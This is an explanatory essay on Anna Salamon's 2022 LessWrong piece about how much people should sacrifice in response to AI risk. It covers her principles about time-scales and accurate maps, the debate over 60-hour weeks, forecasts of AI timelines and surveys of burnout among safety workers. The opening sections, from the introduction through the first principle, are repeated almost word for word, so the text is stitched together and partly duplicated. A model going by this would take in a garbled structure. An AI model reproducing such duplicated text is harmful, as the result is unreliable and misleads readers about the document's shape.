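# Anna Salamon's "What should you change in response to an 'emergency'? And AI risk"

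## The essay, its setting and its two principles

*What should you change in response to an "emergency"? And AI risk* is an essay by Anna Salamon about how much of ordinary life a person should give up when people around them call something an emergency. She published it on the web forum LessWrong on 18 July 2022. She mostly has AI risk in mind, the danger that very powerful AI systems will kill everyone or leave humanity with no control over its future. Various people had told her that they had put parts of their normal lives on hold because of this danger, and she wanted to work out when doing so makes sense. She puts "emergency" in quotation marks and uses it for any situation that people present as urgent enough to justify suspending parts of normal life, whether or not it is. She concludes that heavy sacrifice makes sense when the danger is close and one knows what to do about it, and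 she thinks people mostly don't know what to do about AI risk.

Salamon left graduate school in philosophy in 2008 to work on AI risk, according to the staff page of the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR). In *What's going on at CFAR?* (2025), she recalled that the whole field then amounted to maybe five full-time jobs, with the hours spread over perhaps twenty people. She founded CFAR, a non-profit, with Julia Galef, Valentine Smith and Andrew Critch in 2012, according to CFAR's *Mission* (a later CFAR fundraising page gives 2011). Its main business is a retreat of four and a half days where about 25 guests practise techniques for thinking and deciding, and some of those guests went on to work on AI safety. So when Salamon writes about people who rearrange their lives around AI, she is writing partly about people she taught and partly about herself. In a footnote to *CFAR update, and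 New CFAR workshops* (2025), she said that fear and urgency had helped create "tricky dynamics" in her earlier work, and pointed to the 2022 essay as a partial treatment of them.

The essay appeared on LessWrong, a forum for people who want to reason and decide better. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the forum in 2009. Because he also co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an early AI safety organisation, he drew in many readers who care about both reasoning and AI safety, according to the LessWrong FAQ. The readership overlaps with effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to do the most good by using evidence and calculation. Many AI safety workers come from EA.

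The mood there in mid-2022 was bad. In April Yudkowsky had posted "MIRI announces new 'Death With Dignity' strategy", whose premise was that humanity was not going to solve the problem of making powerful AI safe and should at least go down trying. On 5 June he listed his reasons in *AGI Ruin* (Yudkowsky, 2022). People normally solve hard problems by failing and trying again, but he argued that the first serious failure with an AI capable enough to kill everyone would also be the last. The builders would therefore have to get it right on the first critical try, and he argued that they were not on course to. He also argued that they could not simply decline to build it, because five other developers would be able to destroy the world a couple of years after the leading one could. In the same months, many readers' timelines (their estimates of how long it will be until very powerful AI arrives)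 were getting shorter.

Salamon said she wrote the essay with a long-standing concern about EA in mind. For five years or more, it had bothered her that too few people had serious hobbies and that many reported they could no longer enjoy an idle Saturday at the beach with friends and some beers. Many had set days aside for it but told her they still couldn't get into the right frame of mind. Rob Bensinger, who wrote some of the longest replies in the comments, said he had read the essay as a reaction to Yudkowsky's "doomy-sounding" posts and an attempt to keep the community from going too far. Salamon said she had not consciously been responding to them.

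Around 2008, Salamon and some others tried to guess what success at drawing people into AI safety would look like at various dates. By 2022, the available funding matched her highest hopes, and the number of people who cared was "pretty good". But she had also hoped that these people would be a varied group who made films and did several kinds of science and engineering while watching for clues about AI. That had gone less well, and she wanted to know why.

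### Principle 1: the time-scale

Salamon describes the essay as a mix of straightforward reasoning and personal opinions that are hard to justify. Its two principles are part of the straightforward reasoning, and neither is specific to AI.

Principle 1 is that the time-scale of the emergency matters. People can get more done now by doing things that leave them worse off later, such as skipping sleep or meals, not exercising or cleaning the house, running up credit card debt, or calling in favours from friends. Salamon calls this borrowing from the future. Skipping sleep may be right for someone who wants to do as much as possible about a problem in the next five hours, but if the aim is to do as much as possible over the next year, they will probably do better to go to bed.

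In an invented example, a person gains 8 hours of work by staying up all night, then loses 12 hours over the next four days, 3 a day, to slowness, mistakes and catching up. If the work is due the next morning, the whole loss comes after the deadline, so the person has 8 extra hours for the work. If it is due a week later, the whole loss comes before the deadline, and the person ends up 4 hours behind. The person is still 2 hours ahead after two days but 1 hour behind after three. In general, borrowing time is worthwhile when the hours gained exceed the hours lost before the deadline.

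Salamon notes that the consequences of drawing on other resources take different lengths of time to appear, though she gives no figures. Most people feel the effects of a skipped meal the same afternoon. Card debt can take months to hurt, and a friend who has done one favour too many may give no sign of it until the next request. Resources with delayed consequences are easy to overuse because drawing on them seems harmless in the first weeks.

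The sum in this principle counts only work on the problem itself. The principle doesn't depend on the person's comfort having any value, so it should persuade even a reader who cares only about the emergency. Bensinger is wary of writing that sets a calm and healthy life against preventing human extinction, but credited Salamon with giving reasons for looking after oneself that hold even if extinction matters overwhelmingly more.

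The other principle is that the relevant deadline is the deadline of the whole problem. In the invented case, a person who treats each day of a year-long project as its own emergency will find that every sleepless night, taken alone, gains 8 hours by morning, but they will still finish the year well behind a colleague who slept. People can divide any long problem into urgent days like this, and I suspect they justify most chronic overwork that way.

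## The essay, its setting and its two principles

*What should you change in response to an "emergency"?* is an essay about how much of ordinary life a person should give up when people around them call something an emergency. Anna Salamon published it on the web forum LessWrong on 18 July 2022. The full title adds "And AI risk", because she mostly has AI in mind: the danger that very powerful AI systems will kill everyone or leave humanity with no control over its future. Various people had told her that they had put parts of their normal lives on hold because of that danger, and she wanted to work out when this makes sense. She puts "emergency" in quotation marks and uses it for a situation that people present as urgent enough to justify suspending parts of normal life, whether or not it is. She concludes that heavy sacrifice makes sense when the danger is close and one knows what to do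 about it, and she thinks that people mostly don't know what to do about AI risk.

Salamon left graduate school in philosophy in 2008 to work on AI risk, according to the staff page of the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR). In *What's going on at CFAR?* (2025), she recalled that the whole field then amounted to maybe five full-time jobs, spread over perhaps twenty people. She founded CFAR, a non-profit, in 2012 with Julia Galef, Valentine Smith and Andrew Critch, according to CFAR's *Mission* (a later CFAR fundraising page has 2011). Its main activity is a retreat of four and a half days where about 25 guests practise techniques for thinking and deciding, and some of those guests went on to work on AI safety. So when Salamon writes about people who rearrange their lives around AI, she is writing partly about people she taught and about herself. In a footnote to *CFAR update, and New CFAR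 workshops* (2025), she said that fear and urgency had helped create "tricky dynamics" in her earlier work, and pointed to the 2022 essay as a partial treatment of them.

LessWrong, which Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2009, is a forum for people who want to reason and decide better. Yudkowsky also co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an early AI safety organisation. According to the LessWrong FAQ, his writing drew in many readers who care about both reasoning and AI safety. The readership overlaps with effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to do the most good using evidence and calculation. Many AI safety workers come from EA.

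The mood there in mid-2022 was bad. In April, Yudkowsky had posted "MIRI announces new 'Death With Dignity' strategy", which took as its premise that humanity would not solve the problem of making powerful AI safe and should at least go down trying. On 5 June, Yudkowsky (2022) listed his reasons in *AGI Ruin*. People normally solve hard problems by failing and trying again, but he argued that nobody would survive the first serious failure with an AI capable enough to kill everyone. The builders therefore have to get it right on the first critical try, and he thought they were not on course to. He also argued that everyone can't simply decline to build it, because two years after the leading developer could destroy the world, five others could too. In the same months, many readers' timelines, their estimates of how long it will take for very powerful AI to arrive, were getting shorter.

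Rob Bensinger, who wrote some of the longest replies in the comments, understandably read Salamon's essay as a reaction to Yudkowsky's "doomy-sounding" posts and an attempt to keep the community from going too far. Salamon replied that she had not consciously been responding to the posts. She was thinking of a problem that had bothered her about EA for five years or more. Too few people had serious hobbies, she said, and many reported that they could no longer enjoy an idle Saturday at the beach with friends and some beers. Many had tried setting days aside for this but told her they still couldn't get into the right frame of mind.

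Salamon also compared the situation in 2022 with guesses that she and some others had made around 2008 about what success at drawing people into AI safety would look like at various dates. The money available matched her highest hopes, and the number of people who cared was "pretty good". But she had also hoped that those people would do more varied things, such as making films and working in several kinds of science and engineering, while looking for clues about AI along the way. That had gone less well, and she wanted to know why.

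### Principle 1: the time-scale

Salamon describes the essay as a mix of straightforward reasoning and personal opinions that are hard to justify. The two principles are part of the straightforward reasoning, and neither depends on anything specific to AI.

The first principle is that the emergency's time-scale matters. People can get more done now at the expense of later by skipping sleep or meals, not exercising or cleaning the house, running up credit card debt, or calling in favours from friends. Salamon calls this borrowing from the future. Skipping sleep may be right for someone who wants to do as much as possible about a problem in the next five hours, but probably not if their goal is to do as much as possible over the next year.

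In an invented example, suppose a person gains 8 hours of work by staying up all night, then loses 3 hours a day for the next four days to slowness, mistakes and catching up. If the work is due tomorrow morning, all the losses come after the deadline, so the person gains the full 8 hours. If the deadline comes after two days of losses, the person is still 2 hours ahead, but after three days they are 1 hour behind. If the work is due next week, they end up 4 hours behind (8 − 12 = −4). Borrowing is worthwhile when the hours gained exceed the hours lost before the deadline.

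Salamon notes that the effects of borrowing from other resources appear after different lengths of time, but gives no figures. Most people feel a skipped meal the same afternoon. Credit card debt can take months to hurt, and a friend who has done one favour too many may give no sign of it until the next request. Resources with delayed effects are easy to overuse because borrowing from them seems harmless for the first few weeks.

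The sum counts only work on the problem itself, without assuming that the person's comfort has any value, so it should persuade even a reader who cares only about the emergency. Bensinger, who is wary of writing that sets a calm and healthy life against the prevention of human extinction, credited Salamon with giving reasons for looking after oneself that hold even for someone who gives extinction overwhelmingly more weight.

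The principle only helps someone who asks how long the whole problem will last. Almost any long problem can look like a string of urgent days. If a person treats each day of a year-long project as its own emergency, every sleepless night will look like a gain by morning, but they will finish the year well behind a colleague who slept.

### Principle 2: the map

Salamon's second principle is that it matters how well we know what to do. She starts by observing that people who feel free, with nothing in particular they have to do, tend to read odd books, try new crafts, fix up their homes and make friends. Most of this builds general-purpose capacities, meaning the skills, knowledge, health, relationships and judgement that help with many problems, including ones nobody has foreseen.

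It can be right to trade these away. Salamon's example is a person who knows they will lose their home unless they pay the mortgage. If keeping the home is important, it may make sense to work over-long hours at a mind-numbing job that "leaves you stupid", because the money will certainly save the home. This person has an accurate map, by which Salamon means a correct understanding of which actions would solve the problem.

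Without such a map, the trade looks much worse. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that giving up one's evenings provides 100 extra hours on one particular plan, while keeping them is worth the equivalent of 20 hours on whichever plan turns out to be right. If the plan is certain to be right, giving up the evenings is worth 100 hours, compared with 20 for keeping them. If it has one chance in ten, giving them up is worth 10 hours on average, and keeping them is still worth 20. The break-even point is one chance in five. Nobody has a good way to measure that figure of 20, and Salamon claims only that where information is poor, general-purpose capacities are "perhaps more likely" to help than whatever one would give them up for.

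She adds that this mostly holds even when time is short, although capacities take years to build and the emergency may be over in two. One reason is that a near deadline doesn't improve a bad plan. The commenter TekhneMakre compared the situation to a software project where the programmers have the wrong theory of the program, and roughly no amount of extra programming will help because they only know how to add special cases. The other reason is that the principle is mainly about keeping capacities one can already use, so a person who is rested and still curious can notice this week that the plan is wrong.

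That person has slack, meaning spare time and attention that lets someone notice and reconsider things. Salamon lists a post on it as related reading. Raemon, in *Slack gives you space to notice/reflect on subtle things*, argues that slack matters most on problems one doesn't understand how to solve, and explains this in terms of exploring (looking for better options) and exploiting (using the best option found so far). A busy person's stray thoughts in the shower go to the current task, but with slack they can wander, which is very useful when the problem is confusing.

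The ability to notice a better plan is worth little if time is too short for anyone to find one and act on it. A long shot may then be the only option left. Salamon says people will "probably mostly" want to protect their capacities, which leaves room for such exceptions.

Ben Pace, another commenter, objected that much of daily life, such as texting, hosting and watching YouTube, makes people happy for the moment and raises their standing among friends. Salamon had written as if time went either to general capacities or to some narrow goal. Pace proposed one big bucket for monkey business and two much smaller ones for Salamon's categories. This seems right about how people spend many evenings, and it narrows what Principle 2 can justify. The principle protects reading, friendships and exercise, but gives no special protection to the rest. Salamon doesn't seem to want it to, since she told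 Bensinger that she was not arguing for "being nice to yourself" with chocolates and cartoons, which in her view don't usually help.

Together, the two principles most clearly support dropping most of normal life when time is short and the map of the situation is good, as in a house fire. If the emergency is long, behaviour should stay closer to normal because the problems caused by neglecting ordinary life will arrive before it ends. Behaviour should also stay closer to normal if the map is poor, because the effort diverted from ordinary life may go into the wrong things.

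### Wake-up calls

An emergency can also act as what Salamon calls a wake-up call, which has little to do with borrowing. This is a shock that leads someone to drop empty habits, supposed obligations and complacency, and to act on what they care about. Salamon had heard that people who come close to death sometimes suddenly get in touch with what matters to them. Her evidence was one friend who had had cancer and some written accounts by strangers, and she says she doesn't know how common it is. She suspects, without much confidence, that some people are drawn to AI risk in the hope that it will be a wake-up call for them.

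When it works, the person ends up with more capacity than before. They find some courage, or face small conflicts they had been avoiding. They make friends now, without counting on a future that may not exist. A researcher might drop work that feels predictable and try something that could yield a new insight. Salamon considers this almost the opposite of borrowing from the future, yet the two can seem identical to the people doing them, since either person will say that AI risk made them change everything.

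Salamon suggests looking at how the person lives. After a wake-up call, she would expect a home that suits its owner, regular exercise, leisure and study that help them understand the world, and an unusual willingness to cut through comfortable rationalisations. Someone who is borrowing from their long-term resources may be living on stimulants in a house nobody would want to live in. They say they "don't have time" for exercise or textbooks, and they lack the free energy to take a full interest in anything new. This is close to what the essay calls burnout, which is working hard at the expense of one's long-term resources and capacities. The term is broader here than the everyday sense of collapsing from exhaustion, and it can apply to someone who still works long hours.

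These signs are rough. An observer can use them to judge whether someone's capacities are in good or bad shape, but not what caused it, since a person may have lived in a squalid flat long before hearing of AI. The signs are more useful for judging change over time, especially when the observers are friends who knew the person beforehand. Observers can use them without working out the person's motives.

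### Reception

The essay was well received on LessWrong, where it got 340 points and about 60 comments. The moderators also curated it, making it one of the roughly three posts a week that they feature on the front page and email to subscribers. Ruby, who announced the choice in the comments, thought many people would benefit from hearing it right then. In the previous six months, Ruby wrote, people had come to believe that powerful AI would arrive soon and would very probably be bad, and many had taken this as a wake-up call and felt that they had to do something at once. Ruby agreed that it is good to do things, but added that "we have to stay sane."

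LessWrong users later voted on which posts from 2022 had been good or important. *Voting Results for the 2022 Review* (2024) reports that of 5,330 posts, 579 were nominated, 168 reached the final vote and 161 ended with a positive score from the 333 voters. Salamon's essay came 38th (the published list starts from 0 and shows it at 37). Pace doubted her account of daily life but gave the essay +9, the grade for posts a voter considered extremely important. "AGI Ruin" and "Death With Dignity" came first and second.

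## Whether AI risk is the kind of emergency that justifies sacrifice

In the second half of *What should you change in response to an “emergency”?*, Salamon applies her principles to AI. Her argument comes to this:

1. The period of highest risk may be only a couple of years away, or more than thirty.
2. Our maps of how to make AI safe are not accurate.
3. People with a poor map will probably get more use from general-purpose capacities than from whatever they could buy by giving them up.
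4. So the people who worry about AI have their best shot if, as a community, they build capacities that last.

Salamon says her argument relies more on the poor maps than on when AI will arrive. She told one commenter that even if AI arrived in five years, giving up hobbies and deep interests would probably not help in most cases. She says most people who are burning themselves out on a particular path "might, for all I know" contribute at least as much by building capacities. That leaves room for someone who has good reason to think their path works. Salamon grants that a few of the overworked people she sees have a better plan than most, though she has doubts even about them. She is more confident that it makes no sense for people to respond to the urgency of AI risk by burning themselves out on "random ML internships" (ML is machine learning).

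Salamon guesses at what would be worth having as AI approaches, for people who have no plan for making it safe. She wants people to be able to trust each other's words, to keep their integrity when they are afraid or in pain, and to have what she calls spiritual health, which includes being able to love, hope, laugh and form deep friendships. She wants engineering skill, deep scientific knowledge that isn't all about AI, and an understanding of the wider culture. She also wants people to have practice at working in groups and at finishing projects of almost any kind, such as films, books, software or small political experiments. Another item is time, by which she means AI and chip manufacture being less advanced than they might have been. The list ends with machine-learning skills, which she says are in some tension with having more time.

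Salamon still wants people to do the obvious experiments on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend) when they know what those experiments are and can do them without wrecking their capacities. She is also enthusiastic about people pushing their limits on work that excites them, though she admits that this can blur into the overwork she warns about.

### The case for 60 hours a week

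Buck Shlegeris, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, asked Salamon how much burnout she thought was optimal, and tentatively suggested that it might be a lot. Some people are good enough to hire if they can work obsessively for 60 hours a week, but not if they work only 35. Such a person might do the most good in expectation by trying 60 hours, even at the risk of burning out (in the everyday sense) and leaving the field for good. He thought this especially plausible if work done now matters much more than work done later, for instance because many more people will want to do it later.

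As an illustration, if every hour is equally productive, a person who works 60 hours a week for one 52-week year and then quits puts in 3,120 hours. A person who works 35 hours a week puts in 1,820 a year and keeps going. If each year's work is worth a fraction *d* of the year before, the steady worker's total is 1,820 × (1 + *d* + *d*² + ...), or 1,820 / (1 − *d*). The person who quits after a year contributes more only if *d* is below about 0.42, so work would have to lose more than half its value every year.

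That calculation assumes burnout is certain, but Shlegeris was talking about a risk. Suppose the sprinter burns out after a year with probability *p*, and otherwise continues at 60 hours indefinitely. The sprint then comes out ahead whenever *p* × *d* is below 0.42. If *p* is 50%, that requires each year's work to be worth less than about 83% of the previous year's, which is a much easier condition to meet than when burnout is certain.

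The hiring bar changes the calculation again, because at 35 hours a week this person doesn't get the job and has to spend their 1,820 hours a year on other work. If that work is worth nothing, the sprint contributes more at any discount. If it is worth half as much per hour, a sprint that certainly ends in burnout contributes more when *d* is below about 0.71. But someone else would have taken the job. If the next candidate would have done 90% as much, the sprinter adds only the equivalent of 312 hours, while the steady worker adds the equivalent of 910 elsewhere in the first year alone.

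In her reply, Salamon granted that working 60 hours a week would probably produce more than working 35 if one engineering project were all that could affect AI safety and a person's work on it would matter for only a year or two. She didn't think that was the world in 2022. She expected AI to take more than two years, and she thought a young engineer could become productive enough in that time to roughly make up for the growing number of other workers. In the sum, *d* is 0.65 if the value of a standard hour halves each year but the person gets 30% better.

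Salamon had made this mistake herself. In 2009 she decided it was fine to cut corners because she needed to work hard for only five years, maybe ten, after which she would be a negligible part of the AI safety effort. Thirteen years later she still didn't think she was negligible.

Salamon also argued that no single project accounted for most of what mattered and that managers' time was already a bottleneck, so someone just above the hiring bar adds only the difference between themselves and the next candidate. That person could instead be "alive and alert and curious" somewhere else. The work is subtle, since people have to notice when what they are doing has stopped making sense, and then backtrack even if it makes them look bad. Leaving aside short sprints and experiments, she expected that people averaging 35 hours a week would usually do this more than people averaging 60.

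This is a good answer to the claim that later labour counts for little, but it is weaker on risk. Salamon was happy for people to try 60-hour weeks and see how it went, but she had trouble imagining someone who accepts a known probability of burning out, and she apologised in case she was dodging the question. Another commenter, Nisan, suggested trying many jobs to find one where 60 hours is sustainable, which would directly lower *p*. Shlegeris agreed with "a bunch" of Salamon's reply and said he might explain the rest later.

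### What an extra hour is worth

Not all working hours are equally productive. Pencavel (2014), in *The Productivity of Working Hours*, reanalysed records that British investigators collected from munitions factories during the First World War. His main data are 122 weekly observations on four groups of workers, mostly women, who made parts for shells. Up to 49 hours a week, output was proportional to hours. Beyond that, each extra hour added less, and output peaked at about 63 hours. Workers produced about as much in 70 hours as in 56. Working on Sunday reduced the week's output by about a tenth when total hours were the same, so a 48-hour week with Sunday off yielded slightly more than a 70-hour week without a day off.

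On Pencavel's fitted curve, 60 hours produces about 1.6 times as much as 35, compared with 1.7 if output were proportional to hours. Using 1.6 in the first calculation lowers the break-even from 42% to about 37%, which barely weakens Shlegeris's argument. But among 43 women doing a different job, Pencavel found no clear falling-off at any of the hours observed, up to 63 a week. He also measured output in the week people worked, so his results don't show how many would have quit after a year. And the workers were making shells, a job that didn't require them to notice if they were making the wrong thing.

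The curve is more useful for addressing a question from the commenter steven0461, who asked Salamon by what causal path an hour spent on Egyptology, motorcycle repair or fan fiction ends up more useful, at the margin, than an hour spent thinking about AI risk. Steven0461 complained that she hadn't seemed interested in making that argument. She did not reply directly in the thread.

The answer depends partly on how many hours the person already works. At 60 hours a week, an extra hour in Pencavel's factories added only about a fifth as much as an ordinary one. If research is at all similar, an hour of Egyptology only has to be worth more than about a fifth of an hour's work on AI. For someone who works 35 hours, an extra hour adds as much as an ordinary one, and the question is as hard as steven0461 made it sound.

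Salamon's other comments in the thread suggest that she doesn't accept the terms of the question. She told Bensinger that weighing consequences works when your model of the world is good enough, and that at other times she tries to go by something deeper, which she struggled to put into words. She said that hobbies that give you "glimpses of new bits of the universe" come from this deeper source. That may be right, but it gives a sceptic no consequences to compare. The commenter Yitz, who keeps the Jewish Sabbath, said that a random paperback gave him an idea one Saturday for a neglected problem that might be important. One anecdote can't show that this happens often enough to justify the time.

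Pace's remark that much free time goes on monkey business weakens Salamon's argument here. If only a third of the hours someone takes back from work go on anything like Egyptology, each of those hours has to be worth three times as much to justify the time off, unless the other hours at least leave the person less tired. A community may still gain from having a few people with unusual knowledge, since nobody can predict which knowledge will matter. But that is a reason for variety across the community, and it doesn't settle how any one person should spend their free time.

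### Timelines in 2026

The commenter Shmi, also known as Shminux, thought the people Salamon described were treating a marathon as a sprint. Sprinting would make sense if they knew they had five years left and ten years' worth of work to do. In Shmi's view, they had between a few years and a few decades, and didn't know how much work safety would take or whether it was achievable, so they had to pace themselves. Valentine Smith's *Consider chilling out in 2028* (2025) similarly argues that alarm makes sense in a house that is on fire, but that people can't stay alarmed for decades in a house that is slowly sinking into quicksand.

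So far, a steady pace has worked out better than a sprint. Someone who began working 60 hours a week when Salamon's essay came out and quit a year later, in July 2023, would have worked 3,120 hours. At 35 hours a week, they would have worked about 8,000 hours by December 2026.

But the finish may now be close. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), writing for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, report that in November they all forecast that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows development a lot. At that point, a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human team without AI. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, a Korean article on whether anyone can grade such forecasts, reports that an expert panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute gave a median of 2050 for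 a broader milestone, AI that outperforms top professionals across non-physical work at no more than five times the human cost. Because the milestones differ, the two forecasts conflict less than their dates suggest.

There is some reason to favor the earlier dates. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress and found most of them too slow, including his own. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, had underestimated progress the most. Forecasts of short timelines also change a lot. Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for AI that can replace a company's human programmers moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in about three months, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). As late as August, he gave only even odds of a Superhuman AI Researcher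 before 2029.

If human work on AI safety stops mattering on a fixed day, and every hour before then counts equally, sprinting accomplishes more than a steady pace when that day is less than about 21 months away. A 2027 date falls within that window, but the date could be wrong. Suppose the work will matter for either one more year or ten, and the sprint is certain to end in burnout. A person would then need to be about 92% sure of the one-year case for sprinting to be the better choice. At even odds, an hour of work in the one-year case would have to matter about 12 times as much as an hour in the ten-year case.

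People sometimes argue that work aimed at short timelines matters more. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* accepts this for some work, such as detailed plans that use existing techniques. Other work is more valuable if AI takes longer, including building up AI safety research in China and supporting junior politicians. A factor of 12 for all work therefore looks very hard to defend.

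The risk of burnout matters even more to this calculation. If that risk is 50%, and those who get through the first year can keep working 60 hours a week, the required confidence in the one-year case falls from 92% to about 44%. People who know from experience that they can work long weeks without damage have a decent case for doing so now, but those who have burned out before generally don't, even if they believe the forecasts for 2027.

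Another argument for sprinting is that a short period will decide most of what happens. Ajeya Cotra, who works on risk assessment at the AI evaluator METR, calls such a period "crunch time" in Cognitive Revolution's *It's Crunch Time*. The idea can support rest as easily as overwork. *Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research* reports that people occasionally say most of the relevant safety work will be done at crunch time and most work done now is marginal. The post suggests that people who say this are short of ideas, though it grants that the reasoning has a certain logic. If the claim is right, the worst plan is to burn out just before crunch time. A short sprint once crunch time has started would fit what Salamon told Shlegeris, provided the sprinters know what to work on.

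In 2022 Salamon doubted that many of them did. A friend of hers described a gathering of leading EA people where everyone asked which of 30 organisations you worked for, though all agreed that none had more than a 0.1% chance of saving the world. Together, their chances come to at most 3%, and the friend complained that almost nobody discussed the rest.

AI systems that do research would also change Shlegeris's discount. If they take over some kinds of safety research before others, human hours spent on those kinds will soon be worth much less, so people who are good at them have more reason to hurry. Human judgement about what to work on may keep its value for longer, but Salamon thinks long working weeks damage it.

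### When the work might do harm

A bad map might lead people to do harm as well as waste work. Elias Schmied (2026), in *A simple argument for trying less hard*, starts from the possibility that work on AI risk makes things worse. Safety research might speed up AI progress, for example, and regulation might concentrate power in the wrong hands. Schmied doubts several of the worries he lists, but thinks they are very hard to evaluate and can't be neglected. If he is right, the maps are still poor in 2026. He quotes Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, who thinks the odds that his own work on AI does good are worse than 51 to 49. Schmied argues that people in that position need to reason very carefully, but that trying hard makes them more inclined to justify what they are already doing and leaves them less slack to question it. He concludes that, other things being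 equal, they should try less hard.

An example with invented numbers shows how strong this argument could be. Suppose 51% of a person's hours help and 49% do equal harm. A 60-hour week then produces a net 1.2 hours of help. If cutting the week to 35 hours improved the person's judgement enough to raise the helpful share to 51.7%, they would do about as much good. At 55%, they would do nearly three times as much.

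The argument depends on whether long hours distort judgement by even that much. Schmied says the effect is well known in psychology but cites no study. He also argues, more speculatively, that wanting something and believing it are hard to tell apart in the brain. He doesn't claim to know how large the effect is, and he allows that arguments for trying harder might outweigh it.

Schmied considers Salamon's essay one of the closest to his own argument, but thinks it belongs to a school that assumes more safety work is definitely good and looks for the "true" kind. He admits this is a caricature, and it is a little unfair to Salamon, who noticed that machine-learning skills can conflict with having more time. Still, she mostly worries that overworked people will achieve nothing, while his argument should also apply to people who think alignment is fairly easy.

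One commenter suggested that "trying less hard" was the wrong name, since stopping to reflect is also a kind of trying. Schmied describes something closer to rushing less in a direction chosen beforehand. Another commenter, Toby, thought the group's judgement mattered more than each member's. In court, for example, lawyers argue for sides they didn't choose, and the better arguments are still supposed to win. Schmied answered that nobody gets direct feedback about their effect on the long-term future, so bad ideas don't fail the way bad businesses do. He also guessed that the most influential people tend to be among those who work hardest, in which case the distortion would be worst among the people whose judgement matters most.

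Toby also pointed out that leaving work undone might do harm, just as doing it might, and that being unsure which is worse doesn't by itself favour doing less. Schmied agreed that he wasn't recommending doing nothing, and said the distortion was only one consideration to weigh against others.

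## Why people burn out over AI risk, and why claims of emergency spread

How much Salamon's advice matters depends partly on how many people are giving up too much, and her evidence on that is thin. In *What should you change in response to an "emergency"?* she writes that "a number of people" told her EA or AI safety had cost them the ability to have serious hobbies or intellectual interests. Howie Lempel asked in the comments how many people she meant. She could easily recall five, with names and details, who had brought it up unprompted. With some guesswork, she was inclined to add about twenty more. Some of the twenty had told her that they struggled to keep up hobbies and that they felt haunted by whether they were allowed to "waste" time, but it was Salamon who linked the two. Others had nodded when she described the pattern, and she admitted that she might have primed them.

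Five clear cases show that this happens, but not how often, because Salamon didn't say how many people she might have heard it from. Five out of fifty would be alarming, but five out of a thousand might be normal for any demanding work. The cases are also weak evidence about causes, because many people discover AI safety at about the age when they start their first full-time job, and plenty of people give up the guitar then anyway. When Lempel asked how many of them had a better chance than most of reducing AI risk, Salamon said two of the five and perhaps a quarter of the twenty. So by her estimate, most of these people had lost their hobbies without being unusually well placed to help.

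She had described the same pattern two years earlier, in *Reality-Revealing and Reality-Masking Puzzles* (2020). By then she had talked with "small hundreds" of people who were coming to take seriously the idea that AI might transform or end everything, and had seen that process sometimes disrupt their sleep, their ease with friends and their curiosity about the world. In one of her illustrations, a person wonders whether they can ever buy hot cocoa again, now that the money could go to something important. In another, someone who used to learn mathematics for fun now thinks work labelled as relevant to AI risk is vastly more valuable. These conversations are broader evidence than five cases, but she didn't count how many people had each problem.

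Spencer Greenberg's team at ClearerThinking, which makes self-improvement tools, surveyed people working on existential risk, animal welfare or building the EA community. He described the results in an interview that Rodriguez (2026) recorded in June for 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with roots in EA. Between about 60 and 110 people answered, depending on the question, and they were mostly aged 25 to 45 with less than ten years in the field. Among respondents, 68% had trouble switching off after work, 60% had impostor syndrome, 59% had some experience of burnout, 56% felt guilt and 54% felt anxiety or worry about their work. Few seemed to have a clinical anxiety or depressive disorder, but 52% said that psychological difficulties at least moderately hurt their effectiveness, and 45% had considered cutting back or leaving.

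Burnout here is meant loosely, covering anything from losing motivation to feeling too stressed to function. The 68% who can't switch off are closer to Salamon's concern, since the people she describes had free days but couldn't enjoy them. Even if the sample were random, the 59% would have a margin of error of about 9 to 12 points, and people who were struggling may have been more likely to answer. But the survey covered people still doing the work, so it would have missed anyone who had burned out and left. It also can't show how much of this is specific to AI. In *What happens after we bring people into AI safety*, a resident at Constellation, a workplace shared by many AI safety organisations, reports seeing "a fair amount of burnout" over one summer, which fits the survey but adds no numbers.

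### Rival explanations

Salamon wrote that she wasn't sure why she saw so much burnout, and commenters suggested several causes. Ben Pace associated burnout with jobs that had heavy pressure and little power, management or resources, or with people who had relied on a promise of support and community that turned out to be empty. If these conditions explain the burnout, it should cluster in particular organisations, and people should recover when they move to a better-run one, even if they remain just as worried about AI.

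Salamon liked this observation, but thought that talk of emergency might help explain the bad conditions. She had heard people justify leaving others in poor working conditions by saying that AI risk was too urgent for managers to spend time on improvements. She also suspected that some newcomers half-deliberately avoid checking whether the promised community exists, because hoping it does makes them work harder. Pace thought they were acting out a dream because reality seemed empty. He compared them to cargo cultists, who keep manning their imitation control towers because they know no other way to bring the planes.

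Another commenter, james.lucassen, blamed burnout on pride in hard work. In the marshmallow test, a child who resists eating one marshmallow now gets two later. He described a reverse version, where forcing yourself to work too hard feels virtuous now and leads to burnout later. He had prided himself on his self-control, and noticed only after reading about rest that working late obviously hurt the next day's work. He still prides himself on self-control, but staying up late now feels like failing the test. If this cause is common, many people who burn out should have overworked at school or in earlier jobs, and some should improve without changing their employer or their beliefs about AI.

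Salamon recognised a similar problem in herself, which she called "narrative addiction". She had based much of what she did on one story about how her actions mattered, and this weakened her ability to enjoy leisure or friendships that served no plan. The habit is hard to break because a person who has it tends to schedule leisure as another step in the plan. Rodriguez, who interviewed Greenberg, had believed that she worked hard purely for the sake of impact, but on reflection she realised that part of her wanted people to admire her for it and wanted her manager to see her as a good student. Greenberg warned that people in such communities can end up competing to exhaust themselves the most.

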